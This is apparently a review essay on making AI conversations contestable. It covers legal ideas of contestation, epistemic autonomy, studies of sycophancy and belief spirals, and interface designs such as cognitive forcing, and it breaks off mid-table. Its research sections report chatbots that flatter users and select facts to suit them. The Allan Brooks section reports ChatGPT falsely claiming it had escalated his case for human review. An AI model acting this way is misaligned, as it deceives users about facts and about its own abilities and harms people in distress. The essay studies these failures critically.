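# Designing AI conversations that users can contest and step back from

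## What it means to contest a conversation and to step back from it

A system is contestable if people can challenge what it says or decides, and if a sound challenge changes the result. Lawyers and designers developed the idea for automated decisions about people, such as when a bank's software refuses a loan or a welfare office's software stops a benefit, and the person affected wants someone to review the decision. Conversations with AI systems raise a related problem but are harder to contest, because someone who discusses a question with a chatbot for an hour may come away with a changed mind and no single statement to object to.

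### Contesting a decision

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) traces contestation to the appeals, complaints and counterclaims people have long used to challenge courts and officials. It also describes a procedure by Lyons and colleagues for challenging an AI system's decision. After the system decides, the operator tells the person what the decision is and that they can contest it, explains the decision, and provides a way to object. If the person objects, the decision is reviewed.

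Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, define contestable AI systems as open and responsive to human intervention throughout their life cycle, which takes in the design stage as well as the time after a decision. From a review of the literature they drew five features:

- Built-in safeguards limit what the system can do on its own, for instance by running each decision past a second system and sending disagreements to a human.
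- Interactive controls let people correct or override an output, or add context that the system lacked.
- Explanations cover how the decision came about and also why the operator considers it a good one.
- Intervention requests let the person ask for a human review, by someone with the authority to change the outcome.
- Tools for scrutiny, such as records of training data and performance, let outsiders examine the system as a whole.

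The framework rests on a small set of papers, and its designers had not yet tried it out in practice.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines precisely when a person has grounds to contest a decision in cases like the loan. Let p(x) be the true probability that an applicant with features x will repay. Under its own rule, the bank should lend when p(x) is above some threshold τ, but it has only a model's estimate of p and a file on the applicant that may contain errors. If the estimate and the file lead to a different decision from the one p(x) would have given, the applicant has grounds to contest it. The grounds are stronger if the applicant would in fact have repaid. Useful evidence includes a wrong entry in the file, a neglected fact that would overturn the decision, or a disagreement between equally well-supported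 models.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which means treating the refusal as correct and advising the applicant on how to get a better result next time, for example by paying off a debt. They also show that the popular techniques for explaining a model's output can at most reveal an error somewhere among cases similar to the applicant's. That is not enough to overturn the decision, so an explanation alone does not make a system contestable.

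Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision when an organisation makes certain decisions about them solely by automated means. It applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the organisation bases on a contract or the person's consent. Ordinary chat falls outside it because the system makes no such decision about the user. In *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, Bayamlioğlu classes the right as a due process provision, and due process requires a decision to appeal and someone to hear the appeal.

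The EU is now amending the regulation. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early draft by the member states dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but the final text is still undecided.

### What changes in a conversation

In an invented case, a user has quarrelled with a brother about money and is deciding whether to cut him off. The user handed over 3,000 dollars last year, the brother has not paid it back, and the user tells an AI system the whole story. The system first treats the matter as one of personal boundaries, which is reasonable. By the tenth turn, the two are listing earlier occasions on which the brother let the user down. By the twenty-fifth, they are working out how to tell the parents, and at the fortieth,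 the user asks for help wording a last message. None of the replies contained a false statement, but neither the user nor the system asked whether the brother thought the money was a gift, and the conversation gradually moved from whether to cut him off to how to do it.

Framing is the choice of what a question is about and which considerations count, and it comes before any answer. In this conversation, the question was framed as one about boundaries, but it could have been about debt or a brother in trouble. An assumption is something an answer relies on as true, whether the user said it or the model inferred it. Here, the assumption was that the money was a loan.

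Unlike the bank's customer, the user with the brother gets no letter of refusal or anything like it, so the procedure that Lyons and colleagues describe has no first step. The user will have decided whatever happens to the brother, so an appeal would have to challenge the user's own conclusion.

A chat also has no separate body to hear an objection. Alfrink and colleagues report Sarra's argument that contesting a decision requires a real exchange of reasons, which machines cannot offer, so no operator should fully automate the handling of objections. In a chat, the machine is the only other party, so the system that gave the advice also receives the complaint. This institutional problem remains even though Sarra's doubt about machines may look dated now that AI systems argue rather well.

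The influence is also spread across many turns. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, point out that a conversational agent can change its arguments from turn to turn and adapt them to what the user reveals, and they cite findings that small manipulative cues build up over repeated exchanges. People using a search engine compare sources for themselves, but a chat system, as *Position* (2026) describes it, combines search, evaluation and synthesis in one step, and the user does not see which evidence was left out.

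A user who dislikes the advice can reword the question until they get a kinder answer. This is closer to recourse than to contestation, because the user has changed the input and nobody has established whether the first answer was wrong.

A contestable conversation has to let users notice its framing, object to it, have the objection count, and leave. Noticing means seeing that "boundaries" was one of several ways to interpret the story. Objecting has to be easy even at turn twelve, when the conversation is flowing and an objection feels like a change of subject. Besides closing the window, leaving can mean stopping at turn fifteen with the question still open and taking it to a friend or to the brother.

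Having the objection count is the hardest of these to define. In the loan case, whether the applicant would have repaid settles who was right, but no such fact settles whether to cut off a brother. Parts of that advice do rest on facts, so if the money turns out to have been a gift, the system should drop every later point that relied on a broken promise. An objection about values ("family matters more to me than this") should instead change what the advice gives weight to, since the user is the authority on what they care about. A bad objection should fail. A system prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and validate users even when they are wrong, gives way to any protest, so winning doesn't tell the user whether the objection was good.

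### Thinking for oneself and taking advice

The four abilities matter because of what philosophers call epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to form and revise beliefs by their own assessment of reasons. *Why Think for Yourself?* (Matheson, 2022) quotes a fuller definition by Sandy Goldberg, in which an autonomous person judges on reasons she possesses, appreciates their significance, and could explain if asked how they bear on her conclusion. The user at turn forty meets this definition if they can say why an unpaid 3,000 dollars outweighs a lifetime with a brother, but not if they can only say that the conversation ended up there.

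People can get reasons from others, and help in weighing them, and still be autonomous. On Matheson's account, the opposite of deliberating for oneself is mere deference, which is believing something solely on another's say-so. Matheson's *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* describes two characters who get this wrong: the Maverick, who refuses to take anyone's word and so knows very little, and the Codependent, who hands nearly every question to somebody else. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) extends the point to questions. A question that a user takes on can change their judgment by their own lights, even if it came from an AI system. If the system asks whether the brother saw the money as a gift, and the user thinks again, the new view belongs to the user.

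There is a serious case for deferring more. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that when experts are available, a non-expert should not make up their own mind at all, because the expert's opinion is more reliable. Matheson sees some force in this, since someone who works out the chemical formula of caffeine herself, when she could ask a chemist, is more likely to get it wrong. The argument is weaker in the case of the brother. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy*, deferring to others about facts seems much less problematic than deferring to them about values. The user might sensibly ask the system whether a court would enforce an unwritten loan, but how much loyalty a brother is owed is a question of values.

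The user's sincere agreement at the end does not prove autonomy either. Matheson criticises accounts that require only that people have made their principles their own, since indoctrination can achieve that too. So a user can wholeheartedly endorse the break with the brother without ever having had a chance to question how they reached that decision. This is a reason to let users contest the conversation while it is happening, as well as review its conclusion afterwards.

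### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) treats persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses facts, sound reasons and evidence that the person can examine. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. If the brother has ignored three requests for the money, reminding the user of that is rational persuasion, whereas telling the user that anyone with self-respect would have left by now is manipulation.

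What counts as manipulation is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an influential view, by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of belief change in dialogues with AI, also defines manipulation as hidden influence and adds that it exploits vulnerabilities in beliefs, desires or emotions. But people also call guilt trips and nagging manipulative, even though both are hard to miss.

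The disagreement affects whether disclosure is enough to prevent manipulation. A disclosure tells the user what the system is, what it is trying to do or which tactic it is using. If manipulation is by definition hidden influence, a disclosure that users notice and understand removes it. But if manipulation can also work as open pressure, a guilt trip may still work after it has been disclosed.

Some framing is unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation's odds one way or another, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose it when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. Some defenders of deliberate framing conclude that it therefore cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds by comparing framing to bumping into people on a crowded subway car. Some bumping is unavoidable, but that does not excuse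 a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

A chat system likewise has to start somewhere with the brother, and often nobody will have chosen the starting point to steer the user. Smith and colleagues note that steering can emerge from training without any malicious instruction. Whether this counts as manipulation is debatable, but the user has much the same reason to want to notice the framing and object to it.

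### Measuring influence

Belief shift is the change in a person's rating of a statement over a conversation. If a user rates "I should cut off my brother" at 35 out of 100 before the conversation and 80 after it, the belief shift is 45 points. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, used a similar scale. They counted people who crossed the midpoint to the AI's side separately from people who moved further in the direction they already leaned. They also tested whether participants would act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. Good reasons also change people's minds, so a belief shift is not in itself a harm. Researchers therefore often give the AI a hidden objective and measure movement towards it.

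Compliance is the share of decisions in which users follow the AI's recommendation. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong. Suppose a system makes 20 recommendations, 5 of them bad, and a user follows 15, including 4 of the bad ones. Compliance is 75%, and the user has accepted 80% of the bad recommendations. An interface that lowers compliance to 50% has reduced overreliance only if some of the newly rejected recommendations were bad. Measuring overreliance also requires knowing the right answer, which researchers know for a quiz question but nobody knows in the brother's case.

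Some studies also report the share of people in steered conversations who recognise the steering. This figure needs to be compared with the share who report steering in conversations without any, since a user who suspects every conversation would get a perfect score on the first measure. People may also recognise steering without resisting it. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which people recognised manipulation but did not change their behaviour.

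Counting manipulative tactics cannot replace these measures. In the public-policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative cues when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs. A user watching for appeals to guilt and fear might therefore miss most of what is influencing them.

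### Five views on the remedy

Designers who want to protect the four abilities disagree about where to begin. Some would make the user stop and think. They might use cognitive forcing, an interface step that requires the user to think or respond before going on, or a provocation, a short text beside an AI answer that points out a risk, a gap or an alternative. Others would show the framing and assumptions on the screen, so that the user can strike out "the money was a loan". A more formal approach builds the answer as an argument, for instance as a graph of linked claims, so that removing a supporting claim changes the conclusion. Others would change the model's behaviour so that it gives more of the kinds of reply listed in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), such as asking what matters most to the user or saying that the decision is theirs. Still others would make it easier to leave, with a natural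 place to stop well before turn forty.

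## How a long conversation narrows what users question

A conversation can gradually keep users from asking questions they would otherwise have asked, and all five views respond to this problem. The user with the brother never asked whether the money was a gift, and the question became harder to raise once the talk had turned to how to tell the parents. In a simple probability model, a system that tends to agree can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly.

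### A model of the feedback loop

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who discusses an uncertain claim with a chatbot. The user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that they revise their confidence exactly as the rules of probability require. In the running example, the claim is that vaccines are dangerous. It is false, and the user starts out 50% confident in it. Each round of conversation has four steps:

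1. The user states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to their confidence. Someone who is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately looks up two facts that bear on the question, such as the result of a new study and a news report about a child's reaction to a flu shot. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
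3. The bot picks something to report. An impartial reply gives one of the two facts, chosen at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if the bot has to make it up.
4. The user updates their confidence, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models. The bot only validates the opinion it has just received and has no aim of its own about vaccines.

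Suppose first that the user assumes every reply is impartial. A report of a severe reaction then has probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so it multiplies the odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. A user who starts at even odds reaches 1.5 to 1 (60% confidence) after one such report, 2.25 to 1 (69%) after two, and 3.375 to 1 (77%) after three. A reply on the other side divides the odds by 1.5, which cancels the effect of one report.

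The user's rising confidence also changes what the bot is likely to report next, because a more confident user states the false opinion more often. If half of the replies are sycophantic (π = 0.5), the numbers run as follows:

| Replies so far, all supporting the false claim | User's confidence in it | Chance that the next reply supports it too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 69% | 55% |
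| 3 | 77% | 59% |

With an impartial bot, the last column would be 40% in every row and the user's confidence in the false claim would tend to fall, because the facts favour the truth. With the half-sycophantic bot, two unlucky replies are enough to reverse this tendency, and the user's confidence in the false claim then tends to rise. Once supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by twelve, the user is more than 99% confident, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic delusional spiral. The user's only mistake is misjudging how the bot selects its replies.

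Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate. With an impartial bot, spirals almost never happened. They were significantly more common even at a sycophancy rate of 0.1, and at a rate of 1, half of the users became certain of the falsehood. The other half became certain of the truth, and which belief users reached depended on the opinion they happened to state first. A bot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled users less often at every rate above zero. This suggests that the harm comes partly from the loop between user and bot, in addition to the false information.

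Making the bot truthful helps but does not solve the problem. A sycophantic bot can report only true facts and still choose the one the user will like best. With two facts to choose from, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one that supports the false claim, compared with 40% for a single fact picked at random. In the brother's case, a truthful bot could list every time he let the user down and leave out the times he helped, and someone who checked each reply for accuracy would find no errors.

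### When the user knows about the flattery

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows how the bot works but not how often it flatters. This user starts by treating every possible rate of flattery, π, as equally likely, then estimates π during the conversation, along with the truth about vaccines. If the bot keeps agreeing, the user concludes that it flatters often and discounts what it reports.

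Informed users spiral much less often than naive ones, but at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5 they still spiral significantly more often than they would with an impartial bot. At rates of 0.6 and above the risk falls, because frequent flattery is easier to detect than occasional flattery. Informed users also do worse with a sycophantic bot that selects which truths to tell than with one that makes things up, probably because selection is harder to detect than invention.

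The effect on informed users has to be small, though. Someone with an accurate picture of the bot and of their own starting odds will be wrong at most about 1% of the time when they are 99% sure. So at most about 1% of conversations can end in a catastrophic spiral, averaged over all the sycophancy rates this user considers possible. This limit does not apply to naive users. Chandra and colleagues reply that even small rates matter with enough users, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

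The model's user has no friends, newspapers or second chatbot to consult, and the informed version of that user knows far more about the system than a real person would learn from a warning label. The user and the bot also discuss the same question, whether vaccines are dangerous, in every round, whereas the conversation about the brother moved from whether to cut him off to how to do it. The model therefore explains how a conversation can narrow the evidence a user sees, but it cannot represent a change of framing.

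### Experiments on agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied advice about quarrels, where framing matters a lot. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

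In the main experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned to a version with hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who talked to the critical version, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. In a second experiment, 804 people read a dispute from the same Reddit forum, imagined themselves as its writer and saw a single AI reply. The differences were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points.

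People rated the agreeable version's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. In a later version of the research, published in *Science*, more than 2,400 participants judged the agreeable and the critical AI to be objective equally often, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). One reason may be that the models seldom told users outright that they were right. When a user asked about having pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years, one model replied that the behaviour seemed "to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

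In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeable version was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. In the brother's case, it would be less likely to ask how he saw the money. Cheng and colleagues also point out that a system can endorse a user's view without stating an opinion, by answering "What should I do?" within the terms the user has set. Their headline figures leave out this implicit agreement.

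The experiment lacks a neutral comparison, which is an important weakness. The critical version condemned the user's behaviour, so the difference between the groups may be due as much to criticism making people contrite as to flattery making them stubborn. Users may also have preferred the flattering version simply because they dislike a chatbot that tells them off.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing control group and got a more reassuring result. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest a portfolio or how much money to give another person. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. They then either didn't chat, chatted with an ordinary AI model, or chatted with a version instructed to be more sycophantic. If flattery entrenches people, chatting should push those who lean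 in opposite directions further apart.

The ordinary model flattered users, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning. Yet talking to it brought the two sides closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with no chat. The more sycophantic version, which had a bias of 59 points, weakened this effect but left the two sides no further apart than they were without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the ordinary model to drive people apart.

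Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery, discount it and keep the useful information, much like the informed user in the simulations. In line with this, the two sides moved closer when the model gave a larger share of opposing arguments, and people who used AI at least weekly benefited more than others. The chat also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

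This is good evidence that a sycophantic adviser can be better than none, but it covers decisions, such as how to invest a sum of money, in which the researchers wrote the question and supplied the relevant facts. In a personal quarrel, the system has only the user's account, and it may have no opposing argument to offer unless it asks for one. Each chat also concerned a single decision, which the participant made straight afterwards, so the result is weak evidence about a position that builds up over forty turns.

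Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Together, the two experiments suggest that people prefer agreement to condemnation, but that existing models may already agree about as much as users want.

### What the system learns about the user

Long conversations also give the system personal information, which it could use to flatter more precisely. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested this by giving nine models invented profiles of their users, including age, job and personality. The profiles made the models more emotionally validating, but when users asked for personal advice, they also made the models more willing to question how the user had framed the problem. In disputes about who was to blame, the profiles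 did not affect whether the models accepted the user's framing.

Kelley and Riedl had one AI model defend a position against another in a ten-round debate. The defender gave up its position significantly more often when the challenger cited supposed personal experience than when the challenges were generic. People may argue differently from an AI challenger, but the result suggests that a user who objects with a story from their own life might win the argument for a poor reason.

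In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) followed 22 human users for longer, an average of 26 days. Each user exchanged about 168 messages with "Day", a companion chatbot the researchers had built. In some weeks Day's strategy was to keep digging into whatever the user had mentioned, and in others it was to say it was bored and change the subject. Day also kept a profile of each user and set goals for each session. The researchers disclosed all this only in an interview at the end.

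Many participants felt the pressure and pushed back well before the interview. One answered Day's questions with questions of her own, another took over the role of interviewer, and a third quit a session after ten messages because Day had annoyed her. Twelve of the 22 participants also adjusted their behaviour in response to Day, and one noticed that she had started using exclamation points because Day did. After the disclosure, 12 participants wanted controls, such as a way to tell Day to stop probing when they were tired.

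Yun and colleagues interviewed participants who were mostly in their twenties and recruited through personal contacts, with no comparison group. They asked about people's sense of control but did not measure whether their beliefs changed. The interviews do show that ordinary users can contest the topic and pace of a conversation when a chatbot is pushy, but an agreeable chatbot gives them less to object to.

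### How often it happens in real use

The largest count is from *Who's in Charge?* It covers 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the AI company Anthropic's consumer service. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they measured the potential for these outcomes. An AI model rated each relevant conversation on a scale from none to severe. For distorted beliefs, a conversation might be rated moderate if Claude endorsed a questionable belief, and severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information.

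Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At an assumed 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for instance by acting on it.

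The details resemble the conversation about the brother. When the potential for distorted beliefs was moderate or severe, the distortion most often concerned what other people were thinking or feeling. The system usually contributed by validating what the user already believed, and rarely by inventing something outright. Most users built on the validated belief, few checked whether it was true, and the problem usually grew as the conversation went on. Users who asked for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner was "toxic", also rarely pushed back, but the problem tended not to grow in those conversations, so length alone does not make every kind of dependence worse.

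In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, even when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on the system's advice in ways that did not fit their values, and many of these users expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to be a poor warning of harm until the user notices it.

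These figures warrant caution for several reasons. The ratings come from people who chose to give them and apply to whole conversations, so they don't show whether the same users would have preferred a more challenging reply. The AI model's severity ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but an error of one level matters when severe cases are this rare. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so if the user with the brother sent the last message and regretted it a year later, the count would not include that regret.

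### The case of Allan Brooks

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto, came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He had no psychiatric history, according to a case summary by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. He kept asking whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT assured him more than fifty times that it was. The transcripts contain over a million words. Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, analysed them with Brooks's permission.

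Brooks took his doubts to ChatGPT, the system that had caused them. He asked whether it was just hyping him up, and it responded with more reassurance. Chandra and colleagues note that he came to suspect it of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

Brooks's delusion lasted nearly a month. When he saw through it, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know at once. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation internally for review. Brooks asked whether that was true. ChatGPT insisted that it was, and added that his distress had set off an automatic alert and that it had raised another manually. Some hours later it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not trigger a human review or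 see whether any automatic alert existed.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team and described serious psychological harm. He received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the information it stored about him. When he protested, he received general information about AI errors and an invitation to mark bad responses with a thumbs down. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, but had no more success.

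One case cannot show how common such spirals are, or whether Brooks would have escaped with a less agreeable system. His story became known because it went so badly, and it involved an unusually sycophantic version of ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner described the underlying model as running on overdrive to agree with him. But the transcripts and emails show that a user can object repeatedly and plainly and still find that neither the chatbot nor the company has a working way to act on the objection.

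Adler recommends that companies make sure a chatbot describes its own abilities honestly, for example by giving it a current list of its features and testing its answers regularly. Adler also recommends that they staff their support teams to handle reports like Brooks's, but accepts that this would be expensive and that many support workers are not equipped to deal with users in crisis.

When Adler examined the transcripts, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. According to Fortune, he also thinks the company should have been able to spot some of this behaviour as it happened, without waiting for Brooks to notice it. OpenAI has since announced changes to improve how it detects distress.

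Adler also wants AI companies to disclose more about such cases, but Santa Clara University quotes his warning that they tend to publish material that reflects well on them. That warning could apply to *Who's in Charge?*, since two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, although its findings about user approval are hardly flattering to the company.

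## The case for making users stop and think

Allan Brooks doubted his discovery many times, but he took each doubt to ChatGPT and accepted its reassurance. Some designers would intervene before the user accepts the answer. They think people accept fluent answers by default because the answers look finished and checking them takes work. In their view, more information on the screen does little for someone who isn't reading critically, so the interface should interrupt and invite disagreement.

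Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, base this view on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Fast thinking handles most daily decisions well, so people seldom switch to slow thinking. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people working with an AI system rarely examine each suggestion and instead form a general impression of how good the system is and act on it. An explanation can make this worse, since people may take its mere presence as a sign of competence.

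The term "cognitive forcing" comes from medicine, where diagnostic errors often stem from bias or muddled information even when the doctor knows enough to get the diagnosis right. Clinicians guard against these errors with checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requirements to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that interrupting doctors with such steps as they decide improves diagnosis more than teaching them about bias beforehand.

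Provocations have a separate origin in education. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trace the provocations in *It makes you think* to Salomon's work on computer-assisted learning. Salomon found that occasionally asking students questions, such as what kind of image they had formed from a text, lastingly improved their reading comprehension.

### Four ways to interrupt

In the conversation about the brother, a designer could interrupt in any of these ways:

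- The system asks the user to commit to an answer first. Before giving any advice, it asks what the user would do if they had to decide today, and why. The user then has something to compare the advice with.
- A provocation appears beside the advice. A small box might point out that the advice treats the money as a loan and that the brother may see it differently.
- The system puts its explanation as a question. Instead of explaining that family loans often rest on a misunderstanding, it asks what exactly the brother said when he took the money, and leaves the user to draw the conclusion.
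- A devil's advocate joins in. This is an AI agent with the job of arguing against whatever the conversation is heading towards. At turn twenty-five, when the talk has moved on to telling the parents, it would make the case for keeping the brother.

Requiring users to commit first is cognitive forcing in the strict sense, because they cannot continue until they do, whereas they can ignore a provocation. Questions can be either required or optional. *Questions* (2025) draws on Socratic questioning to classify the kinds that a "reflection machine" could ask people making decisions.

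### Early experiments on forcing and questions

Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave figures to explain them. In a quarter of cases, it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

Some participants saw the suggestion straight away. Others had to decide for themselves before seeing it, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image. Another group worked without AI. The analysis covered 199 people, and the figures below are for the choice of which ingredient to remove.

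| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown straight away | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing therefore undid only part of the damage from bad advice. It also made almost no difference to accuracy across all the questions (57% with forcing and 56% without). Estimates from these averages suggest that people in the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%, probably because their extra caution led them to reject some good suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer committing first to simply waiting.

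Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested questions as a replacement for explanations. Their 204 participants judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some received no feedback, some read explanations from an AI system, and others received the relevant information as questions. The questions made people significantly better at spotting flawed logic than explanations or no feedback did. According to the MIT Media Lab, where the researchers worked, questions also made people more eager to check other sources.

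The AI system in that comparison was always correct, so the result is limited evidence about contesting an answer. It suggests that a good question helps people reach a conclusion the system already has right. A system that has misread the quarrel could ask how often the brother has let the user down, and the user would reason carefully from a bad starting point. Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* recommends placing questions beside AI output but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, so designers should test them on actual users.

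### Provocations in office work

Drosos and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a spreadsheet tool for making shortlists. An AI model suggests criteria, such as the size of the grant a charity has applied for, and ranks the entries by the criteria the user accepts. Twelve people saw a provocation of one or two sentences about each suggested criterion, for instance that a bigger grant might not mean a greater impact. Another twelve used the tool without provocations. Half of each group shortlisted charities, and the other half chose films for a family bad-movie night.

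The provocations had no statistically significant effect on the variety of the shortlists, on what people did with the tool, or on overall scores for reflection and trust. The shortlists were more varied with provocations in both tasks, so a larger study might have found a significant effect on variety.

Contrary to the theory, people who saw provocations agreed less strongly that they had considered whether the AI could be wrong, averaging 3.08 out of 5 compared with 4.08. This was one of 14 questionnaire items, so the result may be a fluke. If it is real, people may have taken the provocations as a sign that the checking had already been done.

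The case for provocations therefore rests on what participants said while they worked. One realised that judging charities on past performance would count against new ones. Another dismissed a provocation about box-office takings as useless, but only after thinking about what would have been useful. Drosos and colleagues selected examples of thinking that appeared only in the group with provocations, so the examples show that a provocation can prompt thought but not how often it does.

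Participants also said they would pay less attention when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake. One compared non-actionable provocations to the warning text they were used to ignoring. A user could easily start to ignore a box that appears beside all forty replies about the brother.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, with 214 people reviewing AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. The tasks included analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. After a first look, each participant followed one of four procedures:

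- One group chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words.
- Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- A third did both exercises.
- The last group simply clicked "Proceed".

Everyone then gave written feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the error. People who looked for assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than people who answered what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked "Proceed". Doing both exercises brought no significant gain either, although people rated the combination as more helpful than either exercise alone. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively without adding to mental load, which is a broader claim than their figures support.

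A further analysis makes the result harder to interpret. The simple comparison treats one person's answers on several tasks as if they came from different people, so Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that corrects for this. In that model, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who looked for assumptions as for people who had no exercise, which would mean the exercise did harm.

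However, the model may have its outcome coded backwards. It puts the four groups in exactly the reverse of their order in the raw data, and it shows people doing better on the plans with errors, when they did worse. If the coding is reversed, looking for assumptions did beat doing nothing. Until someone settles this, the experiment is weak evidence that any of the exercises is better than none, though it suggests that the type of question matters.

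In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant had skimmed a draft and did not know where to begin. They used the assumptions question to work out that the AI had relied on information nobody had given it, a mistake much like mistaking the brother's money for a loan.

### Friction at every turn

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, added obstacles to chatbot conversations. Their 24 participants wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on general topics such as nuclear power. Each person wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and one with each of six obstructive versions of the chatbot. They rated their sense of owning the text from 1 to 5, and paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot averaged 2.

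| What the chatbot does | Rise in felt ownership over the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|
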